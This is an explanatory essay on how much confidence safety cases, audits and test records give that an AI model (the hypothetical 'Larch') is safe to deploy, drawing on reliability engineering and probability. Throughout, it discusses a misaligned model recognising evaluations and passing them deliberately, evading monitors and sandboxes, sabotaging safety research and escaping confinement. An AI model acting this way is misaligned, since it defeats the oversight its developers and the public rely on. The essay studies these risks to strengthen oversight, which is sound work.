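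Bowman concedes that his approach "largely gives up" on highly confident, principled arguments for safety, and he leaves open how much confidence a developer should require before using a model. He claims that developers will reach whatever confidence is attainable in the near future more easily by building and testing checks than by developing a deeper science of alignment. A regulator could agree and still conclude that the attainable confidence is too low.

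### One hidden fault

Bowman himself raises the objection that a single hidden fault may pass every check. This could happen, for example, if a capable model deliberately evades the checks. He thought that a model of roughly human ability would find this extremely hard, because it would have to keep its intentions out of both its internal activity and its written reasoning, and tell real opportunities from a large number of artificial ones.

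Some of these obstacles seem weaker than they did in 2025. Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning unusually well, and Mythos 5.2 often treats audits as tests. Bowman also expected his premises to start failing for systems far more capable than humans. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits Mythos 5.2 with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes. But two months earlier, Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be much worse at AI research than its own researchers and engineers, so it is unclear how close current models are to the level at which Bowman expected his premises to fail.

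A misaligned model can also pass the checks without trying to evade them, because the developer keeps retraining until the warnings stop. Suppose every retrained version of Larch is misaligned in some new way, and the checks together miss one such version in 50. After 50 rounds, the chance that a misaligned version has passed is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. Bowman thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the checks could plausibly run this loop thousands of times, but that with only two or three checks, a handful of rounds could be too many. For 1,000 rounds to carry a risk of only 0.1 per cent, the checks together could miss no more than about one misaligned version in a million. Six checks that each miss one in ten would achieve that if they failed independently, but they would be hardly better than one check if they all missed the same faults.

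One remedy is to hold back new kinds of check until late in the process, so that earlier rounds have not selected for models that pass them. Another is to have researchers who know all the checks build a deliberately misaligned model and try to get it through. The checks need work if the model passes. If it is caught, Bowman counts this as only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in so many other ways. Anthropic has since found that its audits can catch models trained to sabotage the company overtly, though a model that hides its aims is harder to catch.

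### Safeguards and reasons

Having many safeguards on a system is different from having many reasons to believe it is safe, though people easily confuse the two. OpenAI calls its layers of safeguards "defense in depth". Safeguards change what can happen: if a sandbox stops nine in ten of Larch's attempts to reach forbidden files, and monitors independently stop nine in ten of the rest, only one attempt in 100 succeeds. A sixth favourable test of Larch would stop no attempts, but it would give the developer more reason to think that Larch won't make any.

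A developer could put five safeguards around Larch without knowing whether any of them works, or have five good reasons to think Larch is harmless and no safeguards. Safeguards and reasons also fail in different ways. A single event can disable several safeguards at once, for instance if Larch obtains an administrator's password that controls both the sandbox and the monitors. The reasons can all be misleading if one fact other than Larch's safety explains them all.

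Bowman's bumpers include both sources of evidence and safeguards that prevent harm. An audit before release provides only evidence, and it protects people only if the developer responds to a bad result by retraining the model or holding it back. Monitoring after release can stop harmful actions and also provide evidence about the model, and its successes can be evidence that the model is dangerous. If the monitors block 30 attempts by Larch to read forbidden files, the safeguard has worked 30 times. The panel might then lower its estimate of the chance that the safeguards fail, but it would have to raise its estimate of the chance that Larch has harmful aims.

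## How separate pieces of evidence add up

If a structured argument needs all of its claims to be true, each uncertain claim added makes the argument less likely to hold. In contrast, each separate finding that favours a conclusion normally raises confidence in it. Both effects depend heavily on whether the claims or findings can be wrong together.

### Chains of necessary claims

Suppose Larch's developer writes an argument that needs ten claims to be true, and considers each of them 95 per cent likely. If the claims are independent, so that learning about one doesn't change the probability of the others, the chance that all ten are true is the product of the separate chances:

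P(all true) = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Often nobody knows how the claims depend on each other, but there is still a guaranteed minimum. The chance that at least one claim is false cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 10 × 0.05 = 0.50. Therefore:

P(all true) ≥ 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.50

If ten claims each have a 0.95 probability of being true, the probability that all ten are true can be as low as 0.5, but only if no two are ever false together. If the claims are always either all true or all false, it is 0.95. A shared cause of failure therefore makes a chain of claims more likely to hold than if the claims were independent, but it makes agreeing findings less convincing.

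The result, 0.60, is the probability that the argument holds, and Larch may be safe even if the argument fails. For example, Larch might be able to break out of its restricted environment but never try. The argument alone therefore justifies at least 60 per cent confidence in the top-level claim, and any further confidence requires some other reason to think Larch is safe.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues did this calculation for a small part of the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. The claim was that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. For illustration, they assigned a probability of 0.6 to monitoring detecting every new attack within a day, 0.9 to staff revising the safety case within five more days, and 0.8 to the model then going offline within one more day. The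 argument also needed four warrants, each with its own probability. Multiplying all seven probabilities gave about 0.2, and the guaranteed minimum came out below zero, which they rounded up to 0.

Working backwards from 95 per cent confidence in this one claim, Barrett and colleagues found that each of the seven components would need a probability of about 99.3 per cent, by either method. They expected that to be extremely difficult, and a complete safety case would have many more components. Multiplying the probabilities may give too pessimistic a result, because monitoring, revision and shutdown may rely on the same budget and people, and so tend to succeed or fail together. The guaranteed minimum holds even if the components are not independent, although Barrett and colleagues list independence as one of its assumptions.

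A more awkward problem is that thorough arguments score worse. If Larch's developer notices an unstated premise and writes it down with a probability of 0.95, the calculated confidence falls, even though the argument already depended on that premise. Barrett and colleagues applied a method called Assurance 2.0, which lets assessors raise a score by hand to reward small, well-justified steps. They point out that these adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

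### Findings that agree

With agreeing findings, what matters is how likely the findings would be if Larch were dangerous, compared with how likely they would be if it were safe. Bayes' theorem turns that comparison into a probability:

P(dangerous | passes) = P(dangerous) × P(passes | dangerous) ÷ P(passes)

The vertical bar means "given that". P(passes) is the overall chance of passing, which is the chance that the model is dangerous and passes plus the chance that it is safe and passes.

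Suppose the panel starts with a 10 per cent chance that Larch is dangerous. It then gives Larch five independent tests, which a safe model always passes and a dangerous one passes a third of the time. A dangerous model passes all five with probability (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 243, so:

P(dangerous | passes all five) = (0.10 × 1/243) ÷ (0.10 × 1/243 + 0.90) ≈ 0.0005

That is about 0.05 per cent. Each test is weak on its own, since it lets through a third of dangerous models, but together the tests reduce the probability of danger by a factor of more than 200. This is the best case for an overall judgement.

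Now add a common cause. Evaluation awareness is the obvious candidate, so suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a dangerous model recognises all five tests and passes them deliberately. The probability that a dangerous model passes everything is then 0.20 + 0.80 × 1/243, or about 0.203, and the calculation becomes:

P(dangerous | passes all five) = (0.10 × 0.203) ÷ (0.10 × 0.203 + 0.90) ≈ 0.022

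The result is about 2.2 per cent, nearly 50 times as high as before. If Larch is dangerous, the chance that it passed by recognising the tests is now 98 per cent. More tests of the same kind hardly help, because a model that recognises them will pass those too. Even an unlimited number would leave the probability of danger at 2.17 per cent. A single check that the common cause doesn't affect helps much more. Suppose the developer reviews records of real work, and a dangerous model would pass that review a third of the time whether or not it can recognise tests. If Larch passes, the probability of danger falls to about 0.75 per cent.

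The 20 per cent is hard to estimate. The calculation requires the chance that a dangerous model would recognise every test that matters and behave well because of it, but the figures for Mythos 5.2 that cheema examined count the transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a choice. A model might recognise 43 per cent of tests and still fail one of the rest.

Findings can also depend on each other when no single fact explains them all. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses experiments in which separate teams wrote their own versions of the same program, in the hope that the versions would fail on different inputs. Using several versions did improve reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Part of the reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version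 fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

Dangerous models may similarly vary in how hard they are to catch. If half of them fail every test and the other half pass each test two-thirds of the time, a dangerous model still passes any given test a third of the time on average, as before. But the chance that it passes all five is now 0.5 × (2/3)⁵, or about 6.6 per cent, and after five passes the probability of danger is 0.7 per cent instead of 0.05 per cent. The probability is higher because the same models are more likely to pass each test, even though none of them recognised a test. Checking each test separately would not have shown this problem.

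### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to believe when an expert report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's figure assumes that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability that a decision-maker needs is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

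The report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose the argument has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, and that the risk is 10 per cent if it is. Then:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

An argument that a risk is one in a billion supports a risk estimate of only about one in a thousand. Almost all of that estimate comes from the possibility of a flaw in the argument, so it would be the same if the report had calculated one in a trillion.

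A 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw is not unusually high. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe a safety argument that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, had a less than two in a billion chance per year of creating a form of matter able to consume the Earth. The argument had around 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of error overall.

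That argument turned out to have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth's survival of natural particle collisions, but any observer would find that their planet had survived, however dangerous such collisions were. The accelerator had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, less than one in a trillion per year. So an argument can be flawed while its conclusion is true, and the overall risk estimate depends heavily on P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails.

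Ord and colleagues concede that people usually have very little idea how likely disaster is if the argument is flawed. A 10 per cent chance is less far-fetched for an AI model than for an accelerator destroying the planet, because if the argument fails, the panel is left with roughly what it believed beforehand. Larch's panel earlier multiplied three estimates and got a risk of 1 in 2,500, well below the developer's limit of 1 in 1,000. With a 1 per cent chance of a flaw and a 10 per cent risk if there is one, the figure rises to about 1 in 700 and Larch fails. To stay within the limit, the panel would have to be about 99.4 per cent sure that its reasoning was sound.

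Ord and colleagues argue that when a reported probability is already tiny, almost any alternative value is higher, so a flawed report is more likely to have underestimated the risk than overestimated it. They also argue that evidence can be sufficient even though every argument might be flawed, because a second, independent argument reduces the chance that all of them have failed. They praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for using two such arguments. The analysis argues that any microscopic black holes would evaporate at once. In case that physics is wrong, it also argues from the observed ages of dense stars that the black holes would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth.

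Larch's developer could similarly use a safety case and a panel's overall judgement to check each other. This would help most if the two came from different people and relied on different evidence. If both relied on the same 2,000 simulated situations, one fault in the simulation could make both wrong.

### How much a clean test record can show

Let p be the chance that a system fails in one trial, and suppose that trials are independent and resemble real use. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that fits reasonably well with a clean record, set this chance at 5 per cent and solve for p:

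(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

Larch's 40 failed attempts to break out therefore show only that its success rate on such tasks is probably below 7.5 per cent. The 2,000 simulated situations give a tighter bound of 0.15 per cent. But if Larch met 10,000 comparable situations in six months of use, a rate of 0.15 per cent would still mean about 15 cases of serious misconduct. Showing that the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials without a failure. Showing the same for the sample limit mentioned earlier, one chance in ten million per year of an event with 1,000 deaths, would take 30 million years of operation without such an event.

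Littlewood and Strigini wrote about requirements of this order. Critical systems in airliners, for example, had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a system has run for t₀ hours without failing. With their way of representing ignorance, the chance that it runs for another t hours is:

P(no failure for t more hours) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

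If t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To get an even chance of a billion hours without failure, an observer would first have to observe the system run without failure for just as long, about 114,000 years.

An observer who already has good reason to trust the system needs less testing, but the conclusion then rests almost entirely on that prior trust. In one example, the aim is an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and the developer can test for only 1,000. To conclude that the system meets this aim, the observer has to more or less believe it before testing starts.

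Littlewood and Strigini looked for other evidence that might justify such trust and found each kind too weak. One kind is a developer's track record. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the observer started with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). For Larch, which had three well-behaved predecessors, that is 4 in 5. Even this figure assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and nobody had a good way to measure similarity for software. Repairs also weaken the evidence, because a repair can introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failure can show that it hasn't. Retraining Larch after a bad audit would similarly weaken the evidence from its earlier behaviour.

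Mathematical proof avoids the need for so many trials, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings. Larch's developer has no formal description of sabotage, so it cannot prove that Larch will not commit it. Littlewood and Strigini thought combining all these sources would support somewhat stronger claims, though nowhere near as strong as one failure in a billion hours. Better statistical methods would not help, because there is too little evidence to analyse.

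They saw one reasonable solution, which was to arrange the software's surroundings so that nobody needs it to be so extremely reliable. Under guidelines for British nuclear plants, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Larch's developer could likewise limit Larch's access so that even a sabotage attempt every few months would do little damage. A few thousand trials might then be enough.

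### Arguments with two legs

Engineers sometimes support one claim with two separate arguments, or legs, such as statistical testing and a mathematical proof. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (2004), Bloomfield and Littlewood work out how much the second leg adds to confidence in the claim.

They begin with a single leg based on testing. Let a be the doubt that remains about the claim if the leg's assumptions are true, and let q be the chance that they are false. An assumption might be that the tests represent real use. Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, so the total doubt is at most:

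a × (1 − q) + q

If a and q are both 10 per cent, the doubt is at most 19 per cent, so confidence is at least 81 per cent. More testing can reduce a but not q. Adding a second testing leg replaces q with the chance that both legs' assumptions are false. The table shows the results when each leg's assumptions have a 10 per cent chance of being false.

| Second leg | Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence in the claim |
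|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81% |
| Testing | 10% | 81% |
| Testing | 5% | 85.5% |
| Testing | 1% | 89.1% |
| Proof | 1% | 98.1% |

A second testing leg adds nothing if its assumptions always fail together with those of the first. The proof helps most because the claim is certain whenever the proof's assumptions hold, so the doubt remaining from testing matters only when those assumptions fail. The 1 per cent in the last row assumes that the two legs' assumptions fail independently, which Bloomfield and Littlewood thought unlikely in practice. Engineers who discovered that their tests misrepresented real use would have reason to wonder whether they had also misunderstood the requirements behind the proof.

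*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) builds this kind of dependence into a fuller model. The testing leg needs a correct checker, the program or person that decides whether each output counts as a failure. The proof leg needs a correct specification. Someone who misunderstood the specification may also have built a faulty checker, so doubt about one tends to come with doubt about the other. In one example, each leg alone left a doubt of 0.12 about the claim, and the two together reduced it substantially, to 0.045. Multiplying the doubts as if they were independent would have given 0.014.

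### When good news lowers confidence

In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, the observer starts 99.6 per cent confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The system then passes all 17,921 tests, and the observer's confidence drops to 66.8 per cent.

In this example, the observer expects even an acceptable system to fail about four times in 10,000, or roughly seven times in this test. A test with no failures is therefore suspicious. A checker that misses failures would explain it, so the probability of a faulty checker rises from 0.6 per cent to 47 per cent. A faulty checker often goes with a faulty specification, and a faulty specification with a less reliable system, so confidence in the system falls too.

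A second favourable leg can also lower confidence. In a different example, clean testing alone raised confidence from 80 per cent to 99.96 per cent, and a successful verification alone raised it to 96.6 per cent. With both, confidence was 96.7 per cent, so adding the verification to the testing multiplied the remaining doubt by almost 90. In the model, any system will pass verification against a wrong specification, so a pass is partly evidence that the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright accept that some of the inputs may be unrealistic, and take no position on whether real experts' beliefs would produce such results.

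Evaluation awareness could have the same effect on Larch. Suppose reviewers found no lapses of any kind in the 2,000 simulated situations, although even safe models lapse in about one situation in 200 when they think it is real. A safe model that was unaware of the tests would have shown about ten lapses, so it almost certainly would not have produced this record, but a model that recognised the tests might have. If 20 per cent of dangerous models and only 5 per cent of safe ones recognise all the tests, the perfect record raises the probability of danger from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent.

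This example depends on two assumptions. The first is that recognition is more common among dangerous models than among safe ones. If it is equally common, the record leaves the probability at about 10 per cent. The second is that safe models sometimes fail a test. In the earlier calculation with five tests, a safe model always passed, so passing could never count against Larch. Littlewood and Wright prove a similar result for their own model, in which a clean test record cannot lower confidence in the claim that a system never fails. Developers would therefore learn more from a perfect score if they first estimated how often a safe model would fall short of one.

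### Can anyone calculate confidence reliably?

A tested method for turning a whole safety case into one number would be useful. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a NASA report that later became a journal article, examined twelve proposals. Five used networks of conditional probabilities like Littlewood and Wright's, and most of the rest used systems that distinguish disbelief from lack of evidence. The inventors usually supported their method with one worked example that gave a plausible answer, and only two proposals came with any empirical assessment.

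For each method, Graydon and Holloway looked for a case in which it gave an implausible answer, where possible by making small changes to the inventors' own example. They succeeded for nine of the twelve. One of the proposals calculates confidence in a claim as a weighted average of confidence in its supports, which could mislead. If nine of Larch's ten necessary claims each have a probability of 0.95 and the tenth is known to be false, a simple average is still about 0.86, even though the argument fails.

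Graydon and Holloway place the burden of proof on the people who propose a method, even though a method that fails on odd counterexamples might still be useful in ordinary cases. They want controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone uses a method to decide whether to put a critical system into service. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2026) report a new method that avoids those counterexamples. It uses elementary bounds from the same family as the guaranteed minimum for chains, and treats claims differently according to how much they depend on each other. They recommend it only as an additional tool, and still judge an argument mainly by its logic and by how well it withstands challenge.

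These methods also need numbers to start from. Barrett and colleagues tried using language models instead of a panel of human experts to estimate the probabilities at the bottom of an argument, partly so that other people could repeat the process. Repeatable estimates can still be wrong, and models trained on similar text may share the same blind spots. Barrett and colleagues found producing the numbers, which can expose weak points in a safety case, more valuable than the totals.

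The calculation for Larch can be used in the same way, by changing one input at a time. Doubling the number of tests from five to ten lowers the probability of danger only from 2.21 to 2.17 per cent. Raising the chance that a dangerous model recognises the tests from 20 to 50 per cent increases the probability of danger to 5.3 per cent. A developer with a month available would learn more by investigating how well Larch recognises tests than by writing five more.

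## What structure adds, and whether it improves judgement

Larch's developer could compare those two uses of a month only because somebody had written down the inputs. Advocates of safety cases expect similar help from writing down an argument, even one that nobody can quantify. Buhl and colleagues expect a written argument to help people find flaws and gaps, see what follows when the evidence changes, and disagree more clearly. They acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work.

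A small argument is enough to test these expectations. Suppose the developer wants to show that Larch will not corrupt the company's safety research during the six months of internal use. It makes three claims:

1. Larch can change research data only by submitting the change through one gateway. Engineers confirmed this by checking the access settings.
2. A member of staff reviews every change submitted through the gateway.
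3. The reviewers would recognise a harmful change. They caught 48 of 50 harmful changes that the security team planted.

### Five benefits and what each depends on

Writing out the argument can expose assumptions. The third claim depends on Larch's harmful changes being no harder to spot than the ones the security team invented, and a reader may well doubt that once it is written down. But somebody has to notice an assumption before it can be written down. The whole argument also relies on the assumption that Larch would corrupt research by changing data. Larch could do as much damage by recommending the wrong experiments, and nothing in the three claims would prompt anyone to think of that.

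Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, studied how well people notice such omissions. Their participants looked at fault trees, diagrams that sort a system's possible failures into branches, and were "quite insensitive" to what was missing. Adding detail had only small effects, but a branch seemed more important when the researchers split it into two. This probably applies to safety cases, which also divide a risk into parts. A reader who sees a branch for altered data may not notice that there is none for bad advice, and splitting the altered-data branch into "by day" and "by night" could make it look like the main danger. Professional reviewers may do better, because they have more time than participants in an experiment and a duty to look for gaps.

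A gap inside the outline is easier to see. The second claim about Larch has no evidence behind it, so somebody has to find out whether staff review the changes that arrive at three in the morning. However, a writer can fill the gap with something irrelevant, such as the rule book that tells staff to review every change. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, found the same mistake in a real safety case for letting aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. The safety case gave four premises for its claim that there was enough direct evidence that the design of flight crew training was valid. Only one was relevant, and the other three just stated that aspects of the training had been specified.

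In a study by Greenwell and colleagues, two of the researchers independently read three published safety cases, marked any faulty reasoning, and then agreed on a final list. They found 29 fallacies in the aircraft separation case, 14 in a preliminary case for managing European airspace as a whole, and 2 in a case for storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay. About half of the 29 were the same bad inference repeated. Three cases are too few to show how common fallacies are, and both aviation cases were drafts, but they do show that a well-structured argument can still be badly reasoned.

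Structure may also help people locate a disagreement. Two directors who put the risk from Larch at 1 and 10 per cent could go through the three claims and discover that they differ only about the reviewers. They might then settle it by planting 50 subtler changes. This works if they disagree about something in the outline, but one of them may distrust Larch for reasons the outline doesn't cover, or may have picked estimates for the three claims that produce the total they already had in mind. People can also disagree about what is wrong with an argument. In the aircraft separation case, Greenwell's two reviewers each found two passages with misleading or ambiguous language, but they didn't pick any of the same passages. The only thing their lists had in common was the fallacy of using the wrong reasons.

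Readers should also be able to see from the written argument which new facts would overturn the conclusion. If an engineer opens a second gateway in the third month, the first claim becomes false and the developer knows it has to reconsider. A panel that had only called the risk low would have to meet again to find out whether the second gateway mattered. But people sometimes write down one argument and believe the conclusion because of another. If management really trusts Larch because earlier models behaved well, a second gateway won't change its mind. Bad news about those models would, but they aren't in the written argument.

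Finally, an outsider can check the access settings, the review log and the planted changes without having worked with Larch. The outsider still needs access, time and expertise, and Buhl and colleagues warn that safety cases may be long, technical and partly confidential. Greenwell's team chose cases that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Both reviewers noticed that the airspace case ignored what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. They could judge the case's reasoning, but they did not try to judge whether the airspace was safe.

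### Do people reach better answers?

An argument can be easy to examine and still be wrong. Intelligence agencies, which also have to draw conclusions from incomplete evidence, teach their staff a structured method called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst makes a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, rates how well each piece fits each hypothesis, and chooses the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Agencies use it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and trust evidence that supports one's existing beliefs.

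Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method in a randomised trial with 50 British analysts. Half took a half-day course in the method and then used it, while the other half worked however they liked. Each analyst had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. This information let the researchers calculate the right answer, a tribe with a 46 per cent probability.

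| What the analysts did | With the method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive their conclusion was to a change in assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

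The analysts who used the method overlooked less evidence, and far more of them asked what would change their conclusion, as structure is supposed to encourage. Yet they were right about as often as analysts who didn't use it. One likely reason is that the method has no step for considering the tribes' shares of the population, and nearly all of its users ignored them. Nine of the 25 users also reached a conclusion that their own matrix didn't support, so the argument they had written down wasn't what persuaded them.

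Afterwards the same analysts estimated the probability of each tribe. Each analyst's four estimates should have added up to 100 per cent, but the average total was 177 per cent with the method and 154 per cent without it. The researchers then adjusted each analyst's estimates to add up to 100 per cent and averaged them across all 50 analysts, which removed 61 per cent of the original error. Larch's panel could do the same with its members' estimates of risk, with almost no extra work.

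Unlike the matrix method, a safety case does not require anyone to disregard favourable evidence when comparing hypotheses. Other people also review it, whereas the analysts in the trial worked alone. With 50 participants, the trial could also have missed a moderate benefit. The trial's most useful lesson for safety cases is probably that a template can lead people to leave out evidence. If the template for Larch's safety case has no place for the record of earlier models, the authors may omit it, even though an ordinary panel would have thought of it.

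Research on hiring gives a more favourable result for a stricter kind of structure, in which a formula combines the evidence. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, combined 17 studies that compared experts' overall judgements of applicants with the results of a formula. The formula never had information that the experts lacked, yet it predicted job performance more than 50 per cent better, even when the experts knew the job and the organisation well. Earlier research suggests that this is because experts give the same fact more weight for one applicant than for another, and lose more accuracy through this inconsistency than they gain through insight. Even a formula that imitates an expert's own past judgements usually predicts better than the expert.

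A safety case differs from such a formula because somebody still has to judge whether each claim is true. The points system described earlier, in which Larch passes with eight points out of ten, is much closer to one. Employers can check a formula against how their recruits turned out, but nobody can check a points system for Larch that way, because no developer has a record of many comparable models, some of which caused catastrophes. Setting the weights in advance may still reduce inconsistency. If the panel decides beforehand how much four weeks of trial use should count, it can't quietly count them for more because it likes a particular model.

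Direct evidence about safety cases is scarcer still. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, call it "poor", although all three work at York, where much of the method originated. The main study of effectiveness relied on a literature review and interviews with practitioners, and reports on successful projects are "little more than detailed anecdotes". A proper experiment would require doing the safety work on one system twice, which senior managers are unlikely to approve. Habli and colleagues also point out that a safety case almost certainly has some effect, because it uses money that could pay for other safety work. The developer should therefore compare two months spent writing a safety case for Larch with, say, two months spent trying to get harmful changes past the reviewers.

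### Doubts about formal notation

Some researchers want to go further and write safety arguments in symbolic logic, so that a computer can check each step. Patrick Graydon of NASA doubts that anyone has shown this to be worthwhile. He and Holloway had the same doubt about methods for quantifying confidence. According to Habli and colleagues, Graydon has since turned claims about the benefits of safety cases into testable hypotheses. Each specifies a form of argument, a benefit, who receives it, and the alternative it is compared with. For example, one hypothesis might be that a regulator finds more errors in a machine-checked argument than in a prose one. Habli and colleagues want the hypotheses to specify the type of system and its setting too, because a notation that helps with railway signals may not help with Larch.

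The mistakes that Greenwell and colleagues found give a further reason for doubt. They left deductive errors out of their list of 33 safety-argument fallacies because they thought such errors unlikely. The fallacies in the three real cases were mostly irrelevant premises, ambiguous words and missing evidence, which a logic checker would not catch. A computer could confirm that Larch will not corrupt the research if the three claims are true and there is no other way to corrupt it. That check would not reveal that bad advice is another way.

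Automating safety cases could remove part of their benefit. Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work by making engineers understand their system better, which might not happen if software did the work. For example, an engineer who has to write down why staff would catch a harmful change overnight may go and check whether they would.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks that safety cases can do harm. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she objects that people asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. If the security team is asked to show that the reviewers recognise harmful changes, it may plant the kinds of change the reviewers already know about, and stop testing once they have caught 48 out of 50. A team asked to get a harmful change past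 the reviewers might succeed in an afternoon.

The bias could spread to the regulator. In *NYTimes* (2014), a thread on a system safety mailing list, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's view that regulators come to share the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when they should act as adversaries. Peter Ladkin asked in reply why, if the bias is such a big problem, engineers who check civil aviation designs don't suffer from it "in spades". Perhaps they do resist it, but someone would have to measure whether they do.

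Another worry is that employees will spend their time on elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it so. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* warns of this "Paperwork Culture", citing the official report on the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006.

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". The comparison is weak evidence on its own, because offshore drilling would be dangerous under any regulations, and a government may require safety cases precisely where the work is dangerous.

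Habli and colleagues dismiss some criticisms of safety cases, including the claim that developers only write them at the end, but they find the worry about confirmation bias credible. The trial with intelligence analysts is somewhat reassuring, because 16 of the 20 untrained analysts whose working the researchers could classify weighed evidence both for and against each tribe without being told to. But those analysts had no stake in the answer, whereas a developer with a launch date does. Confirmation bias can also affect overall judgements. A panel that wants to release Larch can dwell on the favourable findings just as easily, and it leaves less of a record for a critic to examine.

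### Making people look for doubts

One reply is to change the task, so that the authors of a safety case have to attack it. In eliminative argumentation, a method from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, confidence in a claim grows as people identify reasons to doubt it and rule them out. The method separates doubts about the claim, the evidence and the step between them. For Larch, the authors might write down that:

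- Larch may be able to corrupt the research without changing any data, so the top-level claim may be false.
- The security team may have counted some near misses as catches, so the evidence may be wrong.
- The reviewers may have known that a test was under way, so a good score may not mean that they would catch a real attack.

If the people writing a safety case find ten doubts and rule out eight, they report "eight out of ten", which is a count and not a probability. Under Assurance 2.0, a stricter method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, assessors should accept an argument only if they are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. They keep the doubts they have dealt with on record so that later readers can see why each one failed.

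The general idea has some experimental support. According to the US National Academies, a scientific advisory body, people are naturally good at finding reasons for an explanation they favour, but can produce contrary reasons if someone requires them to. Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment in which people became less inclined to dismiss conflicting evidence after imagining how they would have reacted if the evidence had pointed the other way. In another experiment, a single session with a video game that explained confirmation bias and gave players feedback reduced the bias for at least two months. These experiments measured how individuals think, but did not test whether engineers who search for defeaters find more faults in real systems.

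Telling people to look for contrary evidence is not always enough. The users of the matrix method had learned to look for it, and one step of the method is to list future observations that would support or undermine the conclusion. They proposed 22 observations that could confirm their answer, 19 that could count against it, and 27 that could do either.

A search for doubts also finds only the doubts that people think of, and "eight out of ten" gives no information about an eleventh. Greenwell and colleagues treat "we know of no other hazards" as a fallacy unless the writer can point to a sufficiently exhaustive search. Larch's safety case should therefore describe the search method, who took part and how long it took. Greenwell and colleagues also suggest that an argument based on expert judgement should mention some of the scenarios the panel left out and explain why. If the panel had dismissed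 the danger of bad research advice as far-fetched, for example, a reader could then object.

The developer could also appoint a critic to argue that Larch is dangerous. Nobody then has to attack an argument they wrote, but a critic who privately thinks Larch is safe may raise only the easy objections. Dhami and colleagues studied nine three-person groups of students, all using a shared version of the matrix method. Every group showed confirmation bias, but it was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. The study is too small to settle much, but it suggests choosing a critic who really doubts that Larch is safe.

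Independent review brings in people who had no part in the original argument, and Greenwell's figures give a rough idea of how many fallacies they might miss. In the airspace case, one reviewer found ten fallacies and the other found eight, with four in common. The second reviewer caught 40 per cent of what the first had found. If that reviewer also caught 40 per cent of all the fallacies, there were about 20 in total. Together the two reviewers found 14, so they missed about six. The number missed may well be higher, because a fallacy that one careful reader misses is often hard for the next to see too.

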